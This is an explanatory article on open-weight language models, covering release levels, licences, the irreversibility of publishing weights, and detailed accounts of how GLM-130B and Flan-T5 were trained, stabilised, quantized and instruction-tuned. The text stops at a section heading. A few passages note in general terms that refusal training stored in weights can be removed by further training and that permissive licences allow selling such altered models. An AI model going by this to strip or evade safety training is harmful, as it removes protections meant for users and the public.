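# Open-weight language models: GLM, Flan-T5 and the spread of AI capability

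## What does it mean to publish a language model's weights?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it with a modest amount of code. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. People who use Anthropic's Claude, for instance, send text to a service the company controls and get text back, without receiving a copy of the model.

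Researchers were sharing weights long before anyone argued about it. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay from a software analyst firm, traces the practice back to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Early open-weight language models include GLM-130B, an English-Chinese model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Flan-T5, which Google trained to follow instructions. Both were released in 2022. By 2026, according to RedMonk, nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models came from China, including GLM's successors.

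### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. Software called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

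The parameters are the fixed numbers in those multiplications and additions. Strictly speaking, weights are the parameters that multiply, and a smaller group of parameters is added, but in discussions of release "weights" and "parameters" mean the same thing. Training sets their values. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer hides the next token of a text (or a stretch in the middle), compares the model's prediction with the actual text, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

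Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but often answers questions badly. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after that. Instruction tuning, the method behind Flan-T5, trains the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions with correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people rate as good or that pass automatic checks. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can try to remove it with further training.

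A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic that a training run takes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters, meaning the ones a given token uses. The result is an estimate for one run. It leaves out failed attempts, the extra computation that very long texts require, and the text that a model generates for its own reinforcement learning.

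### What it takes to run a model

Someone who wants to run a downloaded model needs the weight files, the code that arranges those numbers into layers and carries out the calculation, enough memory to hold them, and processors fast enough to get through them for every token. The code is rarely the obstacle, since free programs exist that run most of the popular models. Memory usually is. The rule here is exact as far as it goes:

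memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantization stores parameters in fewer bits, at some risk to accuracy. At four bits, the same model takes a quarter of the space. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes per parameter gives the minimum memory required, because the machine also needs memory for the text it is processing. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but all of them count toward this minimum because the next token may go to any of the experts. Such a model therefore needs a lot of memory relative to the computation it does.

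Anyone can download an open-weight model, but only the small ones fit on a laptop. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk judges it impractical to run locally. Most people who want to use a model that large rent machines or pay a hosting company to run it.

### From a closed service to a full release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of openness, from keeping a model secret to giving everything away. The table follows these levels, with OLMo, a model from the research institute AI2, as the example of the last.

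| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app or website | Use the model through that app | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface | Build the model into their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| An interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
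| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within those limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits | Do all of this for any purpose | OLMo (AI2) |

The large step is from the fourth row to the fifth. In the first four rows, outsiders deal with a system, which is the model plus whatever the company has put around it, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and accounts it can suspend. From the fifth row on, they can have the model without these controls.

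Some models are "gated", meaning that users must accept conditions or provide contact details before downloading them. Meta does this with Llama. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found that gated models' share of downloads rose from almost zero up to 2022 to about 3.6 percent in 2025. Gating gives developers some control over who downloads the files from the official page, but not over the copies those people then make.

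### Why most "open source" models are only open-weight

Companies often describe a release of weights as "open source". In software, the phrase means that anyone may read the source code, change it and pass it on. It fits weights poorly because people can use them to run and alter a model but can't learn from them how the developer made it.

The Open Source Initiative (2024), which approves open source software licences, released a definition of open source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The Initiative holds that these freedoms are meaningful in practice only if the developer publishes the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

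The treatment of training data is disputed. A developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, if it fully describes that data. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* reports the purists' objection that nobody can then independently replicate the model, and accepts this objection as legitimate. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that laws that let a company train on data often forbid redistributing it, so a stricter rule would limit open source AI to a tiny niche.

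Even the more lenient rule excludes most of the well-known names. When volunteers tried the definition out on existing models, T5, the Google model from which Flan-T5 descends, passed. So did OLMo. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, for missing components or for incompatible legal terms. (The Open Source Initiative does not regard these results as certifications.)

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a release into 17 components and grades it by how many the developer includes. The lowest grade, Class III, requires the model's architecture, its final parameters, and documentation that covers test results and describes the data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, and copies of the parameters saved during training. Everything in Class III must carry an open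 licence, and a single restriction on use disqualifies the release from every class. A typical release today has weights, a little code to run them and a technical report, so it reaches Class III at best and falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition.

In a RedMonk survey from around the start of June 2026, 40 of 68 prominent models had downloadable weights, but none of the 40 came with the full training code that open source would require. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Available data does not by itself make a model open source, so open-source models probably made up a smaller share of downloads.

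### What a licence permits

Many model developers have adopted the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which are among the most permissive software licences. Both let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work without publishing their changes, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they have changed, and gives them rights to the contributors' patents on the work. Neither licence restricts what the work is used for, so a company can alter an MIT-licensed model so that it no longer refuses requests, and sell the result, without breaking the licence.

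Other developers set stricter terms, sometimes for only some models in a family. RedMonk notes that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under terms that restrict commercial use. The G7 digital ministers (2026) want to use "open weights" for models under a true open source licence and "weights available" for models whose licence restricts use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures how widely people adopt such models, applies "open-weight" to any downloadable weights, whatever the licence. The broader usage is better for questions of safety, because the licence doesn't change what a downloaded file can do.

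It is also unclear how enforceable any licence for weights is. White and colleagues point out that MIT and Apache 2.0 suit code, whereas weights are data. They call using these licences for weights an untested legal grey area and recommend data licences instead. RedMonk questions whether a licence that depends on copyright has any force over weights, because no settled law makes them subject to copyright. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW, a licence written for models, and reviewers were still arguing over it a month later.

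Licence terms can also be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms expressly forbade. It argues convincingly that who can get the weights matters more than what the licence allows.

### Release goes in one direction

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release afterwards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) regard this asymmetry as one of the defining features of their subject. Several of them work for Z.ai, the company that makes GLM, so the view is not confined to critics of open models.

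A company can change its release policy with each new version of a model, and several have, but it cannot apply the new policy to weights it has already published. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, citing spam and offensive output among its worries, and published them nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, but that had no effect on the copies of GPT-2 that people had already downloaded.

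*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can still do after launch: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the system down. The developer cannot do any of these to a copy on someone else's computer. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person will find the files elsewhere. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

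A developer in doubt has a reason to wait, because weights can be released later but cannot be recalled once they are public. But waiting holds back researchers and smaller companies who would have built on the model, and it achieves little if an equally capable model is already public. Permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own machines keeps its patients' data in the building, and no supplier can withdraw the model or raise the price.

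### Capability diffusion

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from a few developers to many others. Publishing weights is the most direct route. Abilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distillation can spread abilities even from models whose weights stay private. Competitors may also develop the same ability independently.

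Diffusion is different from the lag between closed and open models, which is the time that passes before an open-weight model matches a given closed one. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the two separately in *Open-weight models*, its running collection of measurements. An open-weight model might match the best closed one within months but still need a rack of expensive processors to run. Tse and colleagues argue that because the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to serve and fine-tune, the added risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. How long that remains true for a given ability depends on how soon it appears in a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

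## How was GLM-130B built, and who could run it?

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing start-up Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) trained GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model, between 6 May and 3 July 2022. They wanted a model at least as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's closed 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, but with weights that others could download. Two other open models of similar size came out that year. Meta trained OPT-175B mainly on English, and the BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM-176B on many languages. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the Tsinghua project, including the attempts that failed.

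### Finding the processors

The plan for GLM-130B dates from a meeting at Tsinghua in December 2021. The first difficulty was money, because no organization wanted to sponsor such a large project and let the team give the result away. The researchers began test runs in January 2022 with a small grant of processor time, and soon realized they had badly underestimated the work. More than 30 trials at this scale failed. One trial in April collapsed after a week because parts of the cluster were drawing training examples in different orders, so the input text no longer matched the answers meant to correct the model. While they looked for a sponsor, the researchers also got their code running on several Chinese processors, including the Ascend 910.

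On 26 April Zhipu AI offered the team the use of 96 servers for 60 days. Each server had eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processor at the time, with 40 GB of memory each. No single processor could hold the model, so the team split each copy across 32 processors and ran 24 copies in parallel on different text. The training would have cost $4.9 million at public cloud prices, according to the team's project page of August 2022, which is preserved in RUCKBReasoning's *GLM-130B*.

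The rule of thumb for training compute gives the size of the run:

6 × 130 billion parameters × 400 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations

This figure is consistent with the hardware. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Zeng and colleagues report that 32.5% of this capacity went into the model's own arithmetic. At that rate, 768 A100s would need about 46 days for the training. The run took 58 days, and hardware failures interrupted it many times.

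OpenAI had used almost the same amount of arithmetic to train GPT-3 two years earlier. Tang's *ChatGLM*, a 2023 slide deck by the project's leader, puts GPT-3's training text at 300 billion tokens, which with 175 billion parameters comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

### Filling in blanks

GLM stands for General Language Model, a training method that Du, Qian and colleagues developed on much smaller models in *GLM* (2021). Its central idea is blank infilling, which means hiding part of a text and training the model to restore it. The team's project page illustrates this with the line "Like a complete unknown, like a rolling stone".

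1. The training software picks a stretch of text at random, here "complete unknown", and puts a single marker in its place: "Like a ____, like a rolling stone".
2. The model processes the visible text. Attention, the mechanism that lets the calculation for one token draw on other tokens, runs in both directions here. The calculation for "Like" can use "stone", and the other way round. None of the visible tokens can draw on the hidden words.
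3. The model predicts the hidden words from left to right. It estimates the probability of "complete" given the visible text, then of "unknown" given the visible text and "complete", and finally of an end marker that closes the blank.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the product of these probabilities:

p(complete | visible text) × p(unknown | visible text, complete) × p(end | visible text, complete unknown)

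One marker stands for the whole blank, however long it is, so the model also has to learn how much text is missing. If a passage has several blanks, the model fills them in random order and can use those it has already filled to predict the next.

A GPT-style model processes the same line strictly from left to right, so it has to predict "complete" from "Like a" alone. Even when the full text is already available, as with a user's question, the model processes each word without using the words after it. Google's older BERT uses context from both directions, but it predicts each hidden word separately and needs one marker per missing word, which makes it poor at writing. T5, the ancestor of Flan-T5, also fills in blanks, but it uses one network to read and another to write, while GLM does both with a single network.

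GLM-130B was trained to fill in two kinds of blank, each with its own marker. In 30% of the training sequences, the blanks were short, averaging about three tokens, and together covered 15% of the text. In the other 70%, the model was given only the beginning of the text and had to continue it to the end, as in "Like a complete unknown, ____". The short blanks gave it practice in understanding a passage, and the long ones gave it practice in writing. When a user's prompt has no marker, the software adds the long-blank marker at the end, so the model continues the text.

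A drawback of this method is that the model learns only from predicting hidden tokens, whereas a GPT-style model learns from predicting nearly every token. Du and colleagues nevertheless found a clear benefit at small scale. Their model averaged 77.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, while the larger version of BERT, with the same architecture and training text, averaged 72.0.

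The evidence for GLM-130B is less clear. When Zeng and colleagues restricted its attention to one direction, its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped to about the level of GPT-3 and OPT-175B. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of attention in both directions, because they restricted a model that had learned to use both instead of training a one-directional model from scratch.

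### Two languages and 74 instruction datasets

The training text was about half English and half Chinese, with roughly 200 billion tokens in each. The English came from the Pile, a public collection. Most of the Chinese came from WuDaoCorpora, another existing collection, and the rest came from forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer pages that the team gathered from the web.

Blank infilling on this text used 95% of the tokens. The remaining 5%, or about 20 billion, came from 74 instruction datasets, with tasks such as summarizing an article, judging the tone of a review or extracting names and relations from a sentence. This was an early form of instruction tuning, and the team mixed it into pre-training to avoid damaging the model's ability to write freely. In a test on a 10-billion-parameter version, the instruction data helped most with judging the similarity between texts and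 working out what a pronoun refers to, but it may have slightly harmed results on some other tests.

It also made the model harder to evaluate. The team mistakenly began with a version of the instruction data that included datasets meant for testing, and noticed only after about 20,000 training steps. It then switched to the correct data, but the model still seemed to retain the earlier examples well. The team's project page therefore tells users never to test the model on the listed datasets. Even correct instruction data can distort a comparison. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, GLM-130B scored 85.7% and OPT-175B 36.0%, but GLM-130B had been trained on similar datasets. Zeng and colleagues sensibly kept such results out of their main comparison.

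The clearest gain from the balanced text was in Chinese. GLM-130B outperformed Baidu's ERNIE Titan 3.0, a Chinese-only model with twice as many parameters (260 billion), on all 12 tests. Its average lead was 24.26% on seven tests from the CLUE benchmark and 12.75% on five from its companion, FewCLUE. On two reading-comprehension tests it scored at least 260% higher than ERNIE, perhaps because finding a missing answer resembles the blank-filling GLM-130B was trained on. The instruction data contained none of these Chinese tasks, and the team wrote the test prompts in English, so some of what the model learned from English instructions carried over to Chinese.

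Because GLM-130B was trained on two languages, it saw less English text than GPT-3 or OPT-175B. The project page estimates 200 billion English tokens for GLM-130B and about 350 billion for each of the others. On Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, GLM-130B answered 11.7% correctly, compared with 14.6% for GPT-3 and 13.1% for BLOOM-176B. Zeng and colleagues attribute the lower score to the smaller amount of English. They also suggest that learning from two cultures may explain why GLM-130B showed slightly less stereotyping than GPT-3 on one English test (65.8 against 67.2, where lower is better). This is a guess, because without a one-language version of GLM-130B, which nobody trained, the effect of the second language cannot be separated from that of the training method.

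### Keeping the training from collapsing

Training at this scale can fail suddenly. The loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, may fall for weeks and then jump. Sometimes it comes back down on its own, but the calculation can also start producing values that are not valid numbers, which makes the run unusable.

Much of the trouble comes from storing numbers in 16 bits. The team's format, FP16, cannot hold numbers above about 65,500 and turns very small ones into zero. BLOOM's developers chose a 16-bit format with a much wider range, but it used about 15% more memory in the Tsinghua team's tests, and many processors did not support it. Meta's engineers dealt with OPT-175B's spikes by hand, skipping data and adjusting settings. The Tsinghua team kept FP16 so that the model would work on many kinds of hardware, and spent months looking for what caused the spikes.

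One cause was the depth of the network. GLM-130B passes each token through 70 layers, and each layer adds its own result to a running total. In the usual design of the time, the layers rescale their inputs but never the total itself, which can become extremely large in the deeper layers. Rescaling the total after each addition keeps it within bounds. The ordinary versions of this also collapsed, but a new variant called DeepNorm held:

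output = LayerNorm(α · x + Network(x)), with α = (2N)^½

Here x is the running total that enters a layer, Network(x) is what the layer adds, LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard range, and N is the number of layers. With 70 layers, α is about 11.8, so the existing total counts for much more than any one layer's addition. The team also scaled down some of the starting weights by the same factor, so each layer changes the total only slightly at first. In trials, a rival design became unstable after about 2,500 steps, while the DeepNorm version remained stable.

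The other main cause was the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers. Training calculates a gradient for every parameter, meaning the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the loss. Early in training the gradient for this table was often several orders of magnitude larger than for other layers, and collapses usually came a few steps after a jump in the gradient. The team could not freeze the table, because the model has to learn it. They let a tenth of the gradient through instead:

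embedding = 0.1 × embedding + 0.9 × fixed copy of the embedding

The two terms add up to the original embedding, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the training software treats the second term as a constant, so the gradient passes only through the first and becomes ten times smaller. In an early trial, a model without this change diverged at around 5,000 steps. BLOOM's developers had rescaled the embeddings rather than their gradient, which also improved stability but made the model worse at tasks it had no examples of.

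The team also used 32-bit numbers for one numerically sensitive step in attention. In the final run, the loss diverged only three times, all late in training, and shrinking the embedding gradient further helped stabilize it.

### How GLM-130B compared with GPT-3

The table shows GLM-130B's lead in percentage points, except for BIG-bench-lite, where the lead is in points of normalized score. A dash means Zeng and colleagues did not report a comparable overall result.

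| Test | Lead over GPT-3 | Lead over OPT-175B | Lead over BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 13.0 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 0.9 | – | 12.7 |
| BIG-bench-lite (24 varied tasks), no examples | 9.0 | – | – |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 1.9 | – | – |

GLM-130B's leads on LAMBADA come from the project page. The paper's introduction gives leads of 5.0 points over GPT-3 and 6.5 over OPT-175B, but the paper's results are 80.2% for GLM-130B and 76.2% for GPT-3. That 4.0-point gap supports the project page's smaller lead over GPT-3.

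GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which is best read as a tie. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance alone makes the 0.9-point difference uncertain by roughly 0.6 points, and the team took GPT-3's score from an earlier publication instead of running both models under the same conditions. GLM-130B's score was still rising when its time on the cluster ran out.

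GLM-130B's lead over GPT-3 on BIG-bench-lite shrinks when the prompt includes examples. With no examples, GLM-130B scored 13.3 and GPT-3 scored 4.4, but with three examples the scores were 15.1 and 13.2. Zeng and colleagues suspect that GLM-130B gained little because its instruction data never included examples in the prompt, and so gave it no practice in learning from them. Google's closed PaLM, which is four times as large, gained far more from examples, reaching 37.8 with one example, compared with 14.9 for GLM-130B.

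GLM-130B's lead over BLOOM-176B on MMLU also looks too large. Tang's later slides list BLOOM at 39%, which would cut the lead from 12.7 points to about six. In the 2022 results, BLOOM scored 1% in college computer science, far below what random guessing would score, which suggests an error in the test or the table.

Stanford researchers included GLM-130B in HELM, a broad comparison of language models, and by Tang's reading it matched the original GPT-3 in accuracy, which is consistent with the MMLU result. Matching GPT-3 was an achievement for a university group, but GPT-3 was two years old by then. In Tang's slides, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model from early 2023, scores 70% on MMLU.

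### From a data-centre server to four gaming cards

The team chose the number of parameters to fit a machine. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up

130 billion × 2 bytes = 260 GB

A server with eight 40 GB A100s has 320 GB of memory. GLM-130B's weights take up 260 GB, which leaves 60 GB for the text being processed and the intermediate results. OPT-175B needs 350 GB for its weights alone, so it required the more expensive server with 80 GB per processor.

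Few universities had even the smaller server to spare. On 24 August 2022 the team released a version with weights quantized to four bits, or half a byte:

130 billion × 0.5 bytes = 65 GB

Four RTX 3090s, graphics cards that Nvidia sold to gamers, have 96 GB of memory in total, or 24 GB each. The quantized weights take about 70 GB because some parts of the model stay at 16 bits, according to the team's technical notes, *Quantization of GLM-130B*.

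To quantize the model, the software finds the weight furthest from zero in each row and divides its size by seven to get a step. It then rounds every weight in the row to the nearest whole number of steps, from −7 to 7, and stores that number together with the step. If the largest weight is 0.35, the step is 0.05, and a weight of 0.12 becomes two steps, or 0.10. A single unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole row. If the largest is 3.5, the step is 0.5, and the same 0.12 becomes zero.

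Four-bit quantization worked well on GLM-130B because the model's weights lie close together, with few extreme values. Its accuracy on LAMBADA fell only from 80.2% to 79.5%, and its MMLU score did not fall. BLOOM-176B has more extreme weights, and its LAMBADA accuracy fell from 64.4% to 48.3% even with the best method the team tried. GLM-130B's activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, had extreme values in up to 30% of their dimensions. The team therefore left activations at 16 bits and converted the weights back to 16 bits whenever the model needed them, which saves memory but adds a little computation. Four-bit versions of GPT-style models are now common too.

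Running GLM-130B on four gaming cards was possible but inconvenient. With the fastest software available, they took about 32 seconds to generate 512 tokens, and they ran out of memory on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The computer also needed more than 260 GB of RAM, because the standard loading method first placed the full 16-bit weights there.

Fine-tuning the model took more hardware than running it. To update all the weights, the team had to split the model over 32 processors. The team had more success with a method that trains only 0.1% to 3% as many parameters, which gave comparable results.

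### Applying for the weights

Zeng and colleagues say their goal was a model that "anyone, anywhere can download". Tsinghua University's announcement of 4 August, *GLM-130B* (2022), had a "Download Model" link. But in a later copy of the project page, Ecosyste.ms' *GLM-130B* (2024), this link leads to an online form. People had to apply for the weights and accept the licence before they received the files.

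The team released GLM-130B's code under Apache 2.0 and its weights under a more restrictive license. GLM-130B Model Team's *The GLM-130B License* allows only non-commercial research, and the licensor can revoke it. It bans military and illegal uses, and any act that may undermine China's national security and national unity. Disputes go to a court in Beijing's Haidian district. These terms do not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard for "open source", and in the G7 ministers' terminology the weights would be "available" rather than "open". The release was otherwise generous by today's standards, since the team also published its training code and logs.

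Such application procedures were not unusual in 2022. Meta had one for OPT-175B, and the Tsinghua researchers applied several times over a period of months without getting the weights, so they had to take OPT-175B's results from published sources.

The licence was also the main protection against misuse. Zeng and colleagues measured bias and toxic output, but they describe no training to make the model refuse harmful requests. They acknowledged that people could use it for fraud, propaganda and harassment, but argued that openness was the better defence because researchers need access to a model to study and counter its harms. They added that only governments and large companies could afford to train such models, and that there was no guarantee they would use them well. The argument has some force for GLM-130B, which was about as capable as a model OpenAI was already selling access to, but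 it would be weaker for a model with abilities that nobody else had made available.

According to Tang, more than 1,000 institutions in 69 countries asked to use GLM-130B, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Stanford. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua later relaxed their terms. Zhipu AI allowed commercial use of GLM-4-9B after registration, and OSAI Index's *GLM* lists GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence but with no published training data. A model's size affected who could use it at least as much as its licence did. In March 2023 the team released ChatGLM-6B, a chat model with 6.2 billion parameters that ran on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory. According to Tang's slides from that year, it had already been downloaded more than a million times.

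## What did Flan-T5 show about instruction tuning?

In October 2022 Google researchers released Flan-T5, a family of five open-weight models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. They made it by further training T5, a Google model from 2019, on 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions. The largest Flan-T5 has less than a tenth of GLM-130B's parameters, but it scored about ten points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2022, the researchers also applied the method to PaLM, a much larger Google model that stayed closed.

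### One question, several instructions

Instruction tuning needs many instructions with correct answers. Writing them from scratch is expensive, so researchers convert existing datasets. MNLI, for instance, consists of sentence pairs, each labeled with whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A researcher writes an instruction template with gaps, and software fills them with each pair in turn.

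The table does this for a pair from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced T5. The plain instruction uses a template from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021). The rows below it show the other formats in Flan-T5's training data.

| Format | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
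|---|---|---|
| T5's original label | mnli premise: I hate pigeons. hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. | entailment |
| Instruction | If "I hate pigeons" is true, is it also true that "my feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity"? | Yes |
| Instruction with options | The same question, then a list of the permitted answers: yes, maybe, no | Yes |
| With examples | Two, three or five solved questions of this kind, then the same question | Yes |
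| With reasoning | The same question, then a request to explain the answer step by step | Animosity is strong dislike. Someone who hates pigeons dislikes them strongly. So the answer is yes. |
| Inverted | Write a sentence that must be true if "I hate pigeons" is true. | My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. |

As in pre-training, the software adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer more likely. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, a few-shot prompt contains some, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks for worked reasoning.

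### FLAN and T0

Researchers hoped that a model trained on enough tasks would learn to follow instructions for tasks it had never seen. Wei, Bosma and colleagues tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), using a closed Google model with 137 billion parameters. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets, tuned the model on them, and called the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. Before testing FLAN on MNLI-style questions, they trained a version without datasets of that type or the similar paraphrase datasets.

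FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in the prompt. For this count, the researchers used whichever instruction template had worked best on a separate part of each dataset. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on the same inputs and answers without instructions, it did substantially worse on new tasks. But instruction tuning helped on only three of seven tests where the model had to finish a sentence, a task where an instruction adds little.

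Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity. If this were true in general, instruction tuning would be useless to anyone without a very large model.

T0 came out a month later and showed that it was not. BigScience, the collaboration that went on to train BLOOM, built T0 from the 11-billion-parameter T5. Its open call for templates drew contributions from 36 people at 24 institutions, and by the time of the paper the public collection held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Sanh and colleagues found that T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets, although GPT-3 is 16 times as large. T0 differed from the small FLAN models in architecture, pre-training and variety of templates, so it is hard to say which of these explains its better results.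 BigScience published T0's weights, whereas Google kept FLAN's private.

### How T5 reads and writes

T5 reads its input with one network, the encoder, and writes its output with another, the decoder. In the encoder, each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it. The decoder writes one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens already written. GPT-style models have only a decoder.

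Like GLM-130B, T5 learned by filling in blanks in its training text, which was C4, about 750 GB of English web pages that Google cleaned up and published. T5's decoder writes only the missing pieces, with markers between them. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, pointed out that a model trained only in this way has never read a passage without markers or written an ordinary sentence. They trained T5 further, to continue ordinary text, and both T0 and Flan-T5 start from this adapted version.

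### The 1,836 tasks

Chung and colleagues combined four sources:

- Muffin contains the FLAN datasets plus new dialogue and programming tasks.
- T0-SF contains the T0 tasks that were not already in FLAN. SF stands for "sans Flan".
- Natural Instructions v2, also known as Super-Natural Instructions, supplied more than 1,500 tasks.
- The chain-of-thought data came from nine datasets with worked reasoning.

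The figure of 1,836 tasks depends on what counts as a task. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists 473 datasets behind those tasks, which means that many datasets supplied more than one.

The number of tasks in a source is also a poor guide to its weight in training. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) report in *The Flan Collection* that Muffin made up 46% of the mixture, T0-SF 28% and Natural Instructions 25%. This left only a percent or two for worked reasoning.

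### More tasks, larger models and worked reasoning

Chung and colleagues tuned PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and T5 at its five sizes, and every model improved. Flan-PaLM 540B scored 9.4 points higher on average than plain PaLM. It reached 75.2% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, a record at the time.

Wei and Tay (2022), in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*, put the cost of tuning PaLM 540B at 0.2% of its pre-training compute. PaLM's training text was about 800 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

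pre-training: 6 × 540 billion × 800 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

tuning: 0.2% of this ≈ 5 × 10²¹ operations

The tuning therefore took about a sixtieth of the arithmetic that went into GLM-130B.

Instruction tuning on 282 tasks improved performance sharply, but increasing the number to 1,836 made little difference, according to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*. Longpre and colleagues found that T5's MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, which means that each doubling added a similar amount. Going from 282 tasks to 1,836 is fewer than three doublings, so one would expect a small gain.

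Only the smallest T5, which has 80 million parameters, did best on MMLU when trained on fewer than the full set of tasks. On tasks included in training, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. This looks like a mild form of the crowding that Wei and colleagues had suspected in the small FLAN models, but it did not stop small T5 models from benefiting from instruction tuning.

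The reasoning data had a large effect for its size. Longpre and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter T5 reason through BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than the average human rater. With no examples in the prompt, the model scored 33.9 when trained on the full mixture and 18.2 when trained without the reasoning data.

Even so, these models often did better when they answered directly. In *UL2*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) report that the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 55.1% on MMLU with direct answers and 48.6% when it reasoned first, while Flan-PaLM 540B scored 73.5% and 70.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, reasoning first raised Flan-PaLM's score from 57.9 to 66.3. Flan-PaLM's record of 75.2% on MMLU probably relied on self-consistency, in which the model works through each question several times and the most common answer is used. Wei and Tay report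 that a related model reached 75.4% this way.

### Flan-T5 against T5 and PaLM 62B

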